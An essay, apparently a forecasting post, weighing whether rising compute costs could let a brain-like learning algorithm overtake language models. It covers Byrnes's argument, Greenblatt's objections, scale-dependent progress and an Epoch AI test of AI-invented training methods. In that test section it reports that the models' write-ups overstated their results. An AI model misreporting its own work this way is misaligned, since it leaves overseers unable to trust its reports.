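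These systems show that a model can learn a narrow skill from scratch for very little money. ARC Prize's HRM run on ARC-AGI-1, including training, cost $148.50, or $1.48 per task. Gemini 3 Flash has since done far better on the same puzzles at about a ninth of that cost per task, though its price excludes most of what Google spent on training. Gemini can also write code and answer questions about law, which HRM can't do.

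### Four conditions for overtaking

For rising costs to let a brain-like method overtake language models, four things have to happen:

1. Costs slow language models down before they become general.
2. Somebody finds the new algorithm during the slowdown.
3. The algorithm works at scale, on real jobs as well as puzzles.
4. The companies that build language models don't adopt it first.

If the four conditions were independent and each had an even chance, all four would hold about 6% of the time. The even odds are only for illustration, and the conditions aren't independent. For example, a slowdown would push the big developers to look for a new algorithm as well.

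### Costs and general ability

Costs do not seem likely to stop language models in the next year or so. OpenAI's pretraining sped up in 2026, the price of a given result keeps falling, and chips, power and money look sufficient through 2027.

A later slowdown could still give a rival method more time. Whitfill and colleagues project a delay from 2029 to 2033 in AI completing month-long software tasks, which would give a rival four extra years. But doing such tasks isn't the same as having general ability. Byrnes's test for that is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

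If language models could pass that test with more compute, a delay of a few years would matter a great deal. If no amount of compute would be enough, as Byrnes believes, the rival method could overtake them however long it took to develop, and costs would be irrelevant. The argument from costs therefore matters most to people who disagree with Byrnes about what language models can eventually do.

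### Finding the algorithm in time

Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years runs from 2030 to 2050. If the algorithm were equally likely to arrive at any time in that range, it would have only about a 15% chance of arriving before the end of 2032, when the four-year delay would be nearly over. Byrnes doesn't say that the chances are spread evenly, and he says nobody knows when the algorithm will arrive.

Some readers of his post were more doubtful. One argued that if language models fall short, we have no strong reason to expect something much better within 5 or 10 years, because neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. Another replied that the search is more promising now than in the past, because compute has only recently become cheap enough for many training runs the size of a human lifetime, but still thought such reasons alone shouldn't raise the chance of success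 within ten years above about 25%.

Several alternatives to the transformer exist, but one reader noted that they match it without substantially beating it, and took this as a sign that they all share one bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another pointed out that the bottleneck could come from the whole approach, and that the brain might not share it.

Rising costs would do little to help the search for a more efficient, brain-like method. Byrnes thinks the path to AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish the results, and training runs the size of a human lifetime are already cheap, so chip prices aren't holding these researchers back. A slowdown in language models could still draw more researchers and investors to this work.

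Byrnes answered the objection that someone would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. He suggested that a simple idea can take a long time to find, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that had gone unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. The proof supports his view that a problem can be solvable even after long failure, but it also suggests that AI could help find the missing algorithm, and the companies that build language models have the most AI to use in the search.

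### Working at scale

A method can look good on a small problem and matter little on a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) begin with an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The key innovations they tested in small experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and many of the others they found in the literature added less than another tenfold. They attribute the difference mainly to innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. The standard example is the transformer, whose advantage over LSTMs, the older networks it replaced, grows as models get bigger.

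Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds the same pattern in many past improvements that lowered pretraining loss. Researchers working on toy models could therefore miss a method that needs scale, or overrate one that stops helping at larger scales. Byrnes might reply that small tests are the right ones if the whole human-level system fits on a GPU, but that depends on his low compute estimate being right.

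He also expects the method to mature quickly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that people who work on a machine-learning method get close to its best efficiency fast. Apart from the transformer itself and better settings for it, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than tenfold since 2018. He tests this on nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of training, when GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The roughly 600-fold saving could come from these sources:

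| Source | Saving |
|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 times |
| Better training text | 8 times |

The split is his rough guess, made to check his account, and he says he isn't an expert on training language models. If it's right, the largest share comes from better text, which his brain-like method wouldn't depend on. That would leave less to improve slowly, so the method might go from useless to superhuman within two years.

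Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet developing them took many years. He argues that early versions of a brain-like method would probably be inefficient too, perhaps needing a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Even for AlphaZero, which Byrnes uses as his example, Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more compute.

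If Greenblatt is right, the first useful version of the brain-like method would run on a large cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman one on a gaming GPU. Someone would have to pay for that cluster, so the method would face the same compute limits as language models, at least at first. I think the slower path is more likely, because the small models tested so far show no sign of general ability.

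### Whether the big developers get there first

Researchers at Google invented and published the transformer, and OpenAI was building its GPT models on it within about a year. The companies with the most chips gained the most from the new method. If researchers publish a brain-like algorithm, as Byrnes expects, Anthropic or Google could copy it just as easily.

OpenAI may already be using something like the useful part of HRM. GPT-6 Astra's reported looping resembles the repeated refinement that helped HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model most. There is no evidence that OpenAI took the idea from either, and looped networks are older than both, but the example shows that a large developer can adopt a helpful feature without giving up language models.

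Greenblatt expects developers to mix a new method with imitation of human text. A brain-like algorithm would probably perform better after 10^26 operations of training to imitate the best data, even though people don't learn that way. One reader of Byrnes's post, who has modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, thinks the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a transformer. On this view, language models lack an equivalent of the brain's deeper parts, and AGI will probably look like an existing model with some extra pieces attached. Companies that already have the model, the text and the chips would then have a large head start.

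Byrnes sees fewer advantages for big companies. The new method would look unimpressive until shortly before it became superhuman, so a big company might ignore it. A small group wouldn't need investors' money for chips and could keep its algorithm secret. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI once they knew how. But a company with 100,000 GPUs that learned the algorithm could run far more experiments and copies of the AI than a group with ten, so its chips would still be useful even if training were cheap.

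### AI's record at inventing training methods

Rising costs also give the big developers a reason to become more efficient, as they already have through better training text, shorter reasoning and distillation. Each saving delays the point at which costs limit further growth. A rival method has to beat the language models that exist when it arrives, which will be harder to beat than today's.

Developers hope that AI models acting as researchers will speed this up. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 recovered 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

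That is a poor record for the kind of invention a new learning algorithm would require. It's less discouraging for everyday savings, such as better mixtures of training text, where a model can test each idea with little compute. The test also covers only one method, on a budget that a large company could multiply a thousandfold. Because the tested models were public, the result applies to small laboratories as much as to Anthropic or OpenAI, and neither could have relied on the AI of mid-2026 to find the brain's algorithm.

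AI's record at inventing training methods could improve as quickly as OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 did. If it does, the developers with the most chips will be able to run the most AI researchers, and a slowdown caused by costs would leave a small rival much less time to overtake them.
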